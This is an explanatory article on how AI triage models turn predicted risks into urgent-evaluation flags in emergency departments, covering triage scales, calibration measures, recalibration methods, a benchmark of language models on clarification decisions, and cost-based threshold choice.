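# Risk-threshold flags for urgent evaluation in AI-assisted emergency triage

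## How a predicted probability becomes an urgent-evaluation flag

An urgent-evaluation flag is an automatic notice that emergency department staff should assess a patient sooner. Software raises the flag when a model's estimate of the patient's risk of a dangerous condition, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta, reaches a threshold the hospital has set. The flag changes the order in which staff see patients, but it does not diagnose or treat them. Emergency departments had ways of deciding that order long before they had models.

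An urgent-evaluation flag concerns patients with the most serious problems, so calling it a "fast-track flag" would mislead. In many hospitals, "fast track" is the area for patients with minor problems, whom staff can treat quickly and send home. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term that way.

### Triage by hand

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when more arrive than staff can see at once. A nurse with emergency experience usually does it soon after a patient arrives, using a few questions, a look at the patient and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level). The nurse then picks a level on a fixed scale. About 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index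 Handbook* (2023).

The ESI is a sequence of four questions. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe distress. Any of these means level 2, which includes chest pain that could be a heart attack, even when the patient looks stable. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many different kinds of test or treatment the patient will need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks whether the patient's vital signs are a reason to reconsider the level, as an adult heart rate above 100 would be.

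Most other widely used scales also have five levels. *Artificial intelligence-driven triage in emergency departments* (Akan, Kucuk and colleagues, 2026) lists the Manchester, Canadian and Australian scales beside the ESI, with China (four levels) and Türkiye (three colours) as exceptions. The scales differ more in their time limits. On the Manchester, Canadian and Australian scales, the level determines how long a patient may wait. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* (2026) gives the limits on another national scale, where red patients should see a doctor at once and the colours below red have limits of 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. The ESI sets no waiting times. Its latest edition dropped two questions from the level 2 decision because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels to fit the free beds. The Emergency Nurses Association accepts that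 some level 2 patients will still have to wait. A flag can likewise move a patient up the queue, but the patient may still have to wait for a free bed.

Nurses can under-triage a patient, assigning too low an urgency and risking delay, or over-triage one, assigning too high an urgency and taking beds and attention from others. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both errors across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient went on to need, for example, a ventilator or a critical drug, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resource. By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Nurses assigned 61% of all patients to level 3. The ESI identified 66% of the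 patients who turned out to be critically ill.

This measure is harsh because it relies on what happened later. Among the level 3 patients who needed one class of critical drugs, about half received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar medicine. Some may have been well at triage and worse an hour later. Still, a model could plausibly catch such cases, since the medication list is often already in the record and a hurried nurse may not open it.

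### One patient, from the desk to the flag

Suppose a man of 61 with an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, walks in with sudden pain in his upper back. His vital signs are normal and he was lifting boxes that morning, so the nurse suspects a strained muscle and gives him level 3. Dissection is the most common form of acute aortic syndrome, a small group of such emergencies that staff rarely see. In *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) found 98 cases in 630,275 emergency visits in southern Sweden. Doctors missed 16 of the 98 at first, and in seven of those they suspected a heart attack or a related heart problem. The median time to diagnosis was 19 hours in the missed cases and 2 hours in the others.

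The nurse types in the man's age, complaint, vital signs and known illnesses, and the software passes them to the model. The model is a formula that its developers fitted to the records of past patients with known outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, each item of data adds to or subtracts from a score *z*, and the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The man's score is −2.44, which gives 0.08, so his *predicted risk*, the model's estimate of the probability that he has the named condition, is 8%.

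Next the software compares 8% with the threshold. If the hospital has set the threshold at 5%, the software flags the patient, because it flags any probability at or above the threshold. A message appears on the nurse's screen, perhaps with the items that raised the score. The nurse changes the patient's triage level from 3 to 2 and calls a doctor, who examines him and orders a scan of the aorta. The patient's care doesn't change until the nurse sees the message and acts on it.

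A triage model can use only the information available when it makes its prediction. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the time of prediction at the completion of the triage record at a hospital in Luzhou, China, and excluded everything that came later, such as blood results and scans. A model that uses later data can perform very well on old records but fail at the triage desk, where those data do not exist yet. The Luzhou models did use the nurse's own triage level as an input, so the estimate had to wait for the nurse's judgement and partly repeated it. Logistic regression ranked patients about as well as two more elaborate methods.

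### Triage record, ECG or scan

The triage record is a useful input because nearly every patient has one within minutes, but it contains little information. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, contains more, and the Emergency Nurses Association suggests getting one within ten minutes when chest pain is a concern. Models can detect heart attacks from an ECG, as well as less obvious problems such as a dangerous level of potassium in the blood. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial of a potassium alert. The alert fired for only about 1% of patients without the abnormality, but it missed 48% of those with high potassium.

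Scans give the most information about the aorta but come latest. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionising acute aortic syndrome diagnosis*, describe iAorta, a model that estimates the probability of acute aortic syndrome from a plain CT scan, without the injected dye that doctors normally use to look for the disease. Over two months at one Chinese hospital, 15,584 emergency patients had a plain CT. Twenty-two of them had the syndrome, and iAorta identified 21. These figures are much better than any triage-record model is likely to reach, but they apply only to people whom a doctor has already decided to scan. The man with the sore back is in the waiting room, and of the three flags, only the one based on his triage record could be raised there without a further test.

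### How hard a flag pushes

The mildest flag is an advisory notice. In an inpatient trial of an ECG model for weak hearts, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), the software labelled a recording "AI high risk" when the model's score reached the threshold. Such a label leaves the doctor's response open. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) treats a positive result as a prompt for physician review rather than a diagnosis, and argues that the result's practical value depends on who receives it, how urgent it is and which tests or referrals follow.

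A recommended acuity level influences the nurse more than a notice does, because the nurse can ignore a notice without doing anything but must choose a different level to overrule a recommendation. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied proposes level 1 or 2 when predicted risks exceed set thresholds, and the nurse may accept or overrule the proposal.

Some software goes further and reorders the work before anyone has agreed. It may move a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's list or alert a specialist directly. *Time Is Aorta* (2026) reports a commercial product that notifies clinicians about 28 seconds after a scan ends. In a reader study, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, such help cut the average time from scan to assessment of a dissection from 15.8 minutes to 5.1. But 37% of the patients in that study had a dissection, so the result is a poor guide to how much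 time an ordinary hospital would save. A false alert disrupts more people's work when it summons a whole team, which is a reason to have a person check the case first. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* (2025) describes a system in Brazil that gave priority to ECGs with suspicious changes. A cardiologist at a distant centre confirmed the heart attack before triggering the patient's transfer for treatment.

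### Predicted risk is not confidence

The man's predicted risk of dissection is 8%. If the same model had to answer yes or no, it would answer "no dissection", which has a probability of 92%. That 92% is the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its top answer. Although both numbers come from the same estimate, "92% confident that there is no dissection" sounds like permission to let him wait, while an 8% chance of a disease that can kill within hours does not.

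A probability of 8% is high for acute aortic syndrome. *Decision analytical modelling of strategies for investigating suspected acute aortic syndrome* (Thokala, Goodacre and colleagues, 2024) cites a UK study in which 0.26% of patients with possible symptoms had the syndrome, so 8% is about thirty times the usual figure. Even among patients whom doctors already send for a dedicated scan, only 2.95% have it. Because that is an average, doctors must be scanning many people whose probability is lower still. They do so because a missed diagnosis can be fatal. In the paper's model, 80% of patients with the more dangerous form are alive after two months if doctors find it and operate promptly, compared with 50% if they miss it.

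A hospital might think it careful to flag patients only when the model is at least 90% confident of a dissection, which means a predicted risk of at least 90%. This rule would flag neither the man at 8% nor a patient at 50%. Because dissection is so rare and the model has only triage data, hardly anyone would reach the threshold.

The rule is worse if it means 90% confidence in whichever answer is more likely. With two possible answers, confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it is 92% for a patient with a predicted risk of 8% and for one with a predicted risk of 92%. It is lowest at a predicted risk of 50%, where the case for urgent evaluation is already very strong.

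A model that sorts patients among more than two diagnoses might give the man a 70% probability of a strained muscle, 12% of a heart attack, 10% of a clot in the lung and 8% of a dissection. A screen that displays only the most likely diagnosis would show a strained muscle and hide the 30% chance of a condition that could kill him. The flag must therefore depend on the predicted risk of the dangerous condition, wherever that condition ranks. The model must also be well calibrated, meaning that of every 100 patients who get an estimate of 8%, about 8 have the condition.

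### Hits, misses and false flags in one department

Judging how well a flag works requires data from many patients. In a hypothetical department with 10,000 visits, 200 patients have the dangerous condition. The flag is raised for 80% of those 200 and is not raised for 90% of the other 9,800.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
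| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 80% is the flag's *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition who get a flag. The 90% is its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition who don't get one. A nurse looking at a flagged patient needs a third number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. People easily mistake the 80% sensitivity for this number, but here it is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Six in seven flags are false, but a flagged patient is still seven times as likely to have the condition as the average visitor. Among the 8,860 patients without a flag, 40 have the condition, or about 1 in 220.

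The predictive value also differs from the threshold. If this department flags at 5%, that is the lowest predicted risk that gets a flag, while 14% is the average risk across all flagged patients.

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury* model (2026) tests a model for ambulance crews on Norwegian injury data. Actual practice had 56% under-triage and 31% over-triage. At one threshold, the model would have reduced under-triage to 17% while raising over-triage only to 35%. At a lower threshold, under-triage would have fallen to 5%, but over-triage would have risen to 61%. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary flag.

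Predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 10,000 patients had it, the same flag would produce 16 true flags and 998 false ones, and the predictive value would drop to 1.6%. Real figures show the same dependence. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) used 418,025 emergency stays at a Boston hospital and treated a nurse's choice of level 1 or 2 as a flag for death in hospital or intensive care within 24 hours.

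| What raises the "flag" | Share with the condition or outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen: nurse's level 1 or 2, ages 18–64 | 3.9% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 10.1% |
| Nguyen: nurse's level 1 or 2, ages 80 and over | 12.7% | 88.9% | 48.8% | 20.2% |
| Wu and colleagues: triage-record model, threshold 10.6% | 11.6% | 65.6% | 78.5% | 28.6% |
| Wang and colleagues: plain CT model | 0.14% | 95.5% | 99.4% | about 18% (calculated from the other figures) |

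The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the outcomes and the patients differ. The triage-record model has the lowest sensitivity and the highest predictive value, largely because it covered only patients who went on to observation or hospital care, of whom one in nine became critically ill. The CT model correctly classifies more than 99% of healthy aortas, but most of its flags are false because only about 1 in 700 scanned patients had the disease. In Boston, nurses' sorting was less specific for the oldest patients than for younger adults, but its predictive value was twice as high for the oldest patients.

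The Boston figures also help estimate how much a flag can add to nurses' triage. Suppose the nurses in the hypothetical department assign level 1 or 2 to 86% of the 200 patients with the condition, as in Boston's younger group. The 28 patients left at level 3 or below have the most to gain from a flag. If the model's misses were independent of the nurses' misses, the flag would catch about 22 of them. The true number is probably lower, because a triage-record model uses much the same vital signs and complaints that the nurse has just considered.

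## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is separate from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the condition above patients who don't. Researchers usually report discrimination as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). One way to compute the AUC is to pair every patient who has the condition with every patient who doesn't, then find the share of pairs in which the model gave the patient with the condition the higher risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

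The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. Suppose a software error halves every predicted risk in a hospital that flags at 5%. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the man with the aortic dissection drops from 8% to 4% and loses his flag, as does everyone else whose estimate was at least 5% but below 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would reach the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

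Models in real use can also have similar AUCs but differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year heart risk, tested on 2 million patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated risk, which made it the worse guide to whom to treat despite its slightly higher AUC.

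Studies of AI triage still report discrimination more fully than calibration. A systematic review by Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found a high AUC of 0.874, but also found incomplete reporting of calibration and of performance at particular thresholds. A hospital can't tell from the AUC alone how a 5% risk threshold would perform.

### From the average risk to the subgroup

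The 2019 paper describes four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The 2024 guidance gives measures for them. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version of the guidance in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

A model has *mean calibration* when its average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the condition. The usual measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases, where the expected number is the sum of all the predicted risks. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Mean calibration is easy to achieve and doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In a department where 2% of patients have the condition, a model that gives every patient a 2% risk has perfect mean calibration but can't help staff decide whom to see first.

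*Weak calibration* also requires the right spread. To check the spread, a statistician takes patients with known outcomes and fits a new logistic regression whose only input is *z*, the score behind each predicted risk:

log-odds of having the condition = *a* + *b* × *z*

The *calibration slope* is *b*, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. This is typical of a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. The *calibration intercept* is the value of *a* with *b* fixed at 1, and its target is 0. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk overall.

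ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, and an intercept of 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the score of the man with the sore back raises it from −2.44 to −1.63 and his predicted risk from 8% to 16%. When researchers tested a model of coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its slope was only 0.63. By itself, that slope means a prediction of 90% should have been about 80%, and a prediction of 10% about 20%.

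*Moderate calibration* requires the observed frequency to match the predicted risk at every level of risk, not only on average. Analysts check it with a *calibration curve*, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. To draw the curve, they either sort patients by predicted risk into five or ten groups of equal size or fit a smooth curve through all of them. Grouping is cruder because patients with quite different predicted risks can fall in the same group.

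A flag depends on the part of the curve around its threshold. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates cancer risk in people with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated for predictions up to about 17%, which covered roughly 92% of the patients, but a predicted 30% corresponded to a real risk of about 20%. With this model, a flag at 5% would work as intended, but one at 25% would go to many patients whose real risk was below 25%.

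Estimating a calibration curve precisely takes a lot of data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. A large hospital can collect that many for common outcomes such as admission to intensive care, but 200 cases of acute aortic syndrome would take about 1.3 million emergency visits at the rate Schönbeck and colleagues found in southern Sweden. With smaller samples, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope, but these can be close to their ideal values even when the curve bends away from the diagonal.

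*Strong calibration* would require correct risks for every combination of the model's inputs, which they call utopian. A realistic substitute is to draw separate curves for important subgroups. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows with an invented population why an overall curve isn't enough:

| | Predicted risk | Number of patients | True risk |
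|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The 50 patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an average true risk of 80%, and the 50 with a predicted risk of 20% have an average true risk of 20%, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. With a threshold of 50%, though, it flags ten men whose true risk is 40% and does not flag ten women whose true risk is 60%.

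### What a single number hides

Curves are awkward to compare, so researchers like to reduce them to one figure. The oldest such figure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of patients, *pᵢ* is the predicted risk of patient *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that patient has the condition and 0 if not. Lower is better. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. The analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and observed risk, weighting each group by its size:

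ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of patients in group *k*, *o*ₖ the observed frequency of the condition among them, and *p*ₖ their average predicted risk. The *integrated calibration index* works the same way but uses a smooth curve instead of groups.

Both figures can look good while a flag fails. Suppose that a new model in the hypothetical department of 10,000 visits, 200 of them by patients with the dangerous condition, produces three groups:

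| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Have the condition | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,500 | 0.4% | 34 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 500 | 3% | 60 | 12% |
| High | 1,000 | 10.6% | 106 | 10.6% |

With a threshold of 5%, the software flags only the high group and catches 106 of the 200 patients, or 53%. If the model had given the middle group its true risk of 12%, the software would have flagged that group too and caught 166, or 83%. Yet the ECE is small, at 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, because the error affects only one patient in twenty. The Brier score is 0.0185, compared with 0.0181 if the model had given every group its correct risk.

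The Brier score barely changes because it squares errors. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error of 0.1 in a predicted risk adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk. The score also depends heavily on how common the condition is. A model that gives every patient the average risk *q* scores *q* × (1 − *q*), which is 0.0196 in this department and would be about 0.0026 for a condition affecting 0.26% of patients. Both scores look excellent, but neither model can tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. It is therefore unwise to compare Brier scores between hospitals with different patients, though the score is still useful for comparing models on the same patients.

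Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure closer to how flags work. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest net error in any range of predicted risks, such as everything above 5%, averaged over all patients. Dividing it by the share of patients in a range gives an upper limit on the average error within that range. In the example, the cutoff error is also 0.0045 and the middle group is 5% of patients, so the limit for that group is 9 percentage points, which is exactly the model's error there. The same division is useful with any average error.

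They also prove that no method can reliably estimate the ECE for every model whose predictions vary continuously. Their own measure avoids this problem in theory, but its guarantee is weak at the scale of a hospital. With 10,000 patients, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.22 of the true value 95% of the time. The estimate should usually be much closer than that, but the guarantee is too loose to help detect an error of 0.0045.

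Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is, because an average of absolute gaps counts every chance deviation from the diagonal as an error, in either direction. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, measured the effect with data from a large trial in heart attack patients. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality on 8,830 patients and tested it on samples of different sizes from the same patient population. The average calibration index was 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 and 4.4 in samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 in the small samples. So when a hospital compares the index between a large ethnic group and a small one, the small group will tend to look worse served even if the model is equally accurate for both. The paper's best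 correction reduced the 13.0 to 6.7, which is still too high.

*Top-label* ECE, another version of the ECE, measures the wrong thing for a flag. It compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. The model gave the man a 70% probability of a strained muscle and an 8% probability of a dissection. If 70% of such patients have a strained muscle, the top-label error is zero, even if 20% of them have a dissection, because the calculation never uses the 8%. For a flag, the analyst has to compute the error on the predicted risk of the dangerous condition.

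### Recalibration

When a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, a hospital can often correct the risks without building a new model. The hospital compares predictions with outcomes in patients who were not in the training data, then fits a correction. There are three common methods.

1. An *intercept update* adds one constant to every patient's score *z*, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the observed frequency. It needs only enough cases to pin down the overall frequency. With 98 cases, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 20% either way.
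2. *Logistic recalibration* replaces *z* with *a* + *b* × *z*, estimating both numbers from the data. It can correct the spread as well as the average, but needs cases across the range of predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues describe it as similar to *Platt scaling*, the name more familiar in machine learning.
3. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. The software lines patients up by predicted risk and computes the observed frequency in each small block. Whenever a block has a higher frequency than the next one up, it merges the two and gives both their average. The result is a staircase. Each step needs its own cases, so with few cases the staircase mostly follows chance.

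Applied to the three groups above, they give quite different results:

| Group | Observed | Original prediction | Intercept update | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 12% | 3% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| High | 10.6% | 10.6% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 11.1% |

The intercept update corrects the average prediction but increases the error in the high group. Logistic recalibration does little better, because a straight line can't raise the middle group without moving the others. Neither method lifts the middle group above the 5% threshold, but isotonic regression does, by merging it with the high group. Rossellini and colleagues likewise prove that, with enough data, isotonic regression drives their cutoff error towards zero, whereas Platt scaling may leave a model miscalibrated however much data it gets. The example favours isotonic regression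 because each group is large and the error has an odd shape. With a few dozen cases and a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low, an intercept update would be safer.

None of these methods adds information about the patients. The intercept update and logistic recalibration (with a positive slope) keep patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give patients tied risks but cannot reverse their order. If the middle group really is at higher risk than the high group, as here, it is better to find out what the model is missing. A hospital with enough data can re-estimate all of the model's coefficients. Researchers improved the coronary disease model on the Innsbruck patients this way.

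Correcting the risks also changes which patients cross a fixed threshold. ADNEX had underestimated risk, and after logistic recalibration its sensitivity rose and its specificity fell. Several popular summary measures of classification got worse, even though the predicted risks were more accurate. Any correction will look good on the patients used to fit it, so the hospital needs to check it on a different set of patients.

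### Returning no estimate

Recalibration does not help when a patient is unlike anyone in the data. If a nurse enters a heart rate of 800, or the patient has an illness absent from the training records, the model still produces a number. *Conformal prediction* is a method that lets the software give a less definite answer, or none.

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (Kafentzis and Selisios, 2026) applies it to a model that estimates from cough recordings whether a person has tuberculosis. In a typical version, the developers hold back a set of people with known outcomes and calculate how badly each person's true answer fits the model's output. One simple measure is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. They then find the cutoff that 90% of these values stay within. For a new person, the software keeps every answer whose value is within the cutoff. That may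 leave "tuberculosis", "no tuberculosis" or both. If both remain, staff know that the case is ambiguous. As long as new people resemble those held back, the answers kept will include the true one at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a rare condition, because it is an average over all patients. If 2% of patients have the condition, software that always answers "no condition" is right 98% of the time, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every case. Developers can instead set a separate cutoff for patients who have the condition, but they need enough of those patients to set it.

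Fit can also be measured by how closely a patient's data resemble those of past patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built this into COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When a patient's data look unfamiliar because of an entry error, missing values or a change in the patient population, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. This was meant to reduce false alarms, but in triage it could also lead to missed cases, since a nurse who sees no flag may take "indeterminate" for "low risk". The screen should show that the model gave no estimate, so that the nurse relies on the ordinary assessment.

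### A test of probabilities in patient-facing triage

Recognising that information is missing is harder than detecting odd data, and a recent experiment shows that a good probability score doesn't ensure that a model can do it. In September 2026, *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of actions, against four general-purpose language models. The cases came from CARE-Bench, a public set of reconstructed patient cases in which information arrives in stages. At each stage, a model divided its probability among four actions: ask for clarification, recommend self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. The action with the highest probability counted as the model's choice. The main test covered 135 decision points from 62 cases, and 37 of those points called for clarification.

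The study's main measure of how well a model chooses the right action is macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each of the four actions and averages the results. Its Brier score sums the squared errors over the four actions, so a model that gives each action a 25% probability scores 0.75.

| Model | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Top-label ECE (lower is better) | Recognised need for clarification, of 37 |
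|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0.564 | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 |
| GPT Luna | 0.512 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 |
| Jev | 0.461 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Fixed frequencies, ignoring the patient | 0.131 | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 |

Jev had the lowest Brier score but ranked fourth of five on choosing the correct action, and it identified only 3 of the 37 points where more information was needed. The last row is a baseline that gives every patient the same probabilities, based on how often each action was correct in the development data. It had by far the lowest top-label ECE, although it uses no information about individual patients.

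The rankings deserve some caution. Jev's lead over DeepSeek Flash on the Brier score is 0.02 on 135 points, and You and colleagues give no margin of error for differences between models. Macro-F1 is also a weak basis for ranking, because F1 was the only one of the 32 measures in the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues that failed both of their criteria. But Jev also came fourth on accuracy, at 53%, and its 3 out of 37 is a poor result by any measure. It did much better on urgent cases, identifying 22 of 26, while GPT Sol identified all 26.

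Part of the problem was the rule of choosing the most probable action. Suppose a model gives 40% to non-urgent care and 35% to clarification when clarification is correct. Its choice is wrong, but its Brier score is far better than if it had been certain of the same wrong answer. Software can still use the 35% by comparing it with a threshold instead of looking only at the top answer. The researchers tried this with Jev, using the development data to choose the threshold that identified the most clarification points while keeping false positives to 10% or less. With that threshold, the same four-action probabilities identified 17 of the 37 clarification points in the test data. A separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient, with its own threshold, identified 26.

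Both thresholds exceeded the 10% cap on false positives in the test data. The four-action probabilities produced 16 false positives out of 98 points and the separate question produced 15, while the cap allowed 9. Chance may explain some of the excess, since 98 points from at most 62 cases is a small sample. An untuned 50% threshold on the separate question identified 36 of the 37 points but produced 54 false positives.

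The study was exploratory because the researchers had seen the test labels before planning the analysis. They judged answers against the benchmark's labels, not patient outcomes. They ran the language models in fast settings with little or no reasoning, and did not recalibrate any of the models. On 453 health conversations from another benchmark, Jev again had the lowest Brier score and came second on macro-F1, so its weakness at choosing actions may be specific to the first task. The most relevant finding for a hospital is that false flags exceeded the cap. A threshold that keeps false flags to 10% on past patients may produce 50% more on new ones, even when both sets come from the same source.

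## How the flag threshold is chosen

A hospital that sets a threshold is weighing the harm of missing a patient who has the dangerous condition against the harm of flagging one who doesn't. The worse it considers a miss than a false flag, the lower the threshold should be. A short formula converts that judgement into a threshold percentage.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let *B* be the cost of a missed case and *C* the cost of an unnecessary flag. For a patient with predicted risk *p*, a flag is unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Leaving the patient unflagged misses a case with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *B*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

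(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is the right-hand side of the second inequality. It depends only on the *cost ratio* *B*/*C*, which is how many times worse a missed case is than an unnecessary flag, so the unit of cost makes no difference. With a ratio of 19 to 1, the threshold is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%.

The man with the aortic dissection had a predicted risk of 8%. If an unnecessary flag has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 19, flagging him has an expected loss of 0.92 and leaving him in the queue has an expected loss of 1.52, so the software should flag him. At a risk of 3%, the expected losses would be 0.97 and 0.57, so the software should leave him in the queue.

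The formula also works backwards. Anyone who uses a threshold *t* is treating a missed case as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation, whether or not they have thought about it. That ratio is 9 at a threshold of 10% and 99 at 1%. Much classification software defaults to 50%, which would make a missed dissection no worse than an unneeded examination. Thokala and colleagues used an average risk of 2.95% among patients sent for a dedicated aortic scan, which implies that doctors treat a missed case as at least 33 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

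The rule goes back to a 1975 paper by the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In their version, *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *C* is the cost of treating someone who doesn't. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing, and between the two the doctor tests. An urgent-evaluation flag resembles the testing threshold because it leads to an examination. A 5% threshold can therefore be sensible for a flag, even though no surgeon would operate on a 5% chance of a dissection.

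*B* should include only the harm that a flag would prevent, because some patients with a dissection die even after prompt surgery. If doctors found the dissection in only half of the flagged patients who had one, the benefit of a flag would halve, so a cost ratio of 19 would become 9.5 and the threshold would rise to 9.5%. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends Pauker and Kassirer's rule to treatments that may fail.

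*C* is easy to underestimate. It includes the doctor's time, any scan that follows and the delay to other patients, and the delay grows as the department fills up.

### The cost ratio behind a miscalibrated threshold

The formula needs the patient's real risk, but the software compares the threshold with the model's estimate. If the estimates are wrong, the hospital acts on a cost ratio that nobody chose:

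| Error in the model | Threshold on the screen | Real risk at that threshold | Cost ratio in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| Overstates risk twofold | 5% | 2.5% | 39 to 1 |
| Understates risk twofold | 5% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

When the model overstates risk, staff get flags for patients whose real risk is below the threshold they chose. Understatement is harder to notice. With a 5% threshold, patients whose real risk is 6% or 9% are shown as below 5% and stay in the queue. Errors this large have occurred with ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, whose calibration intercept of 0.81 meant that a displayed risk of 5% was really about 10.6%. A clinic using a 5% threshold would have been acting at odds of about 8 to 1 against malignancy, instead of the intended 19 to 1.

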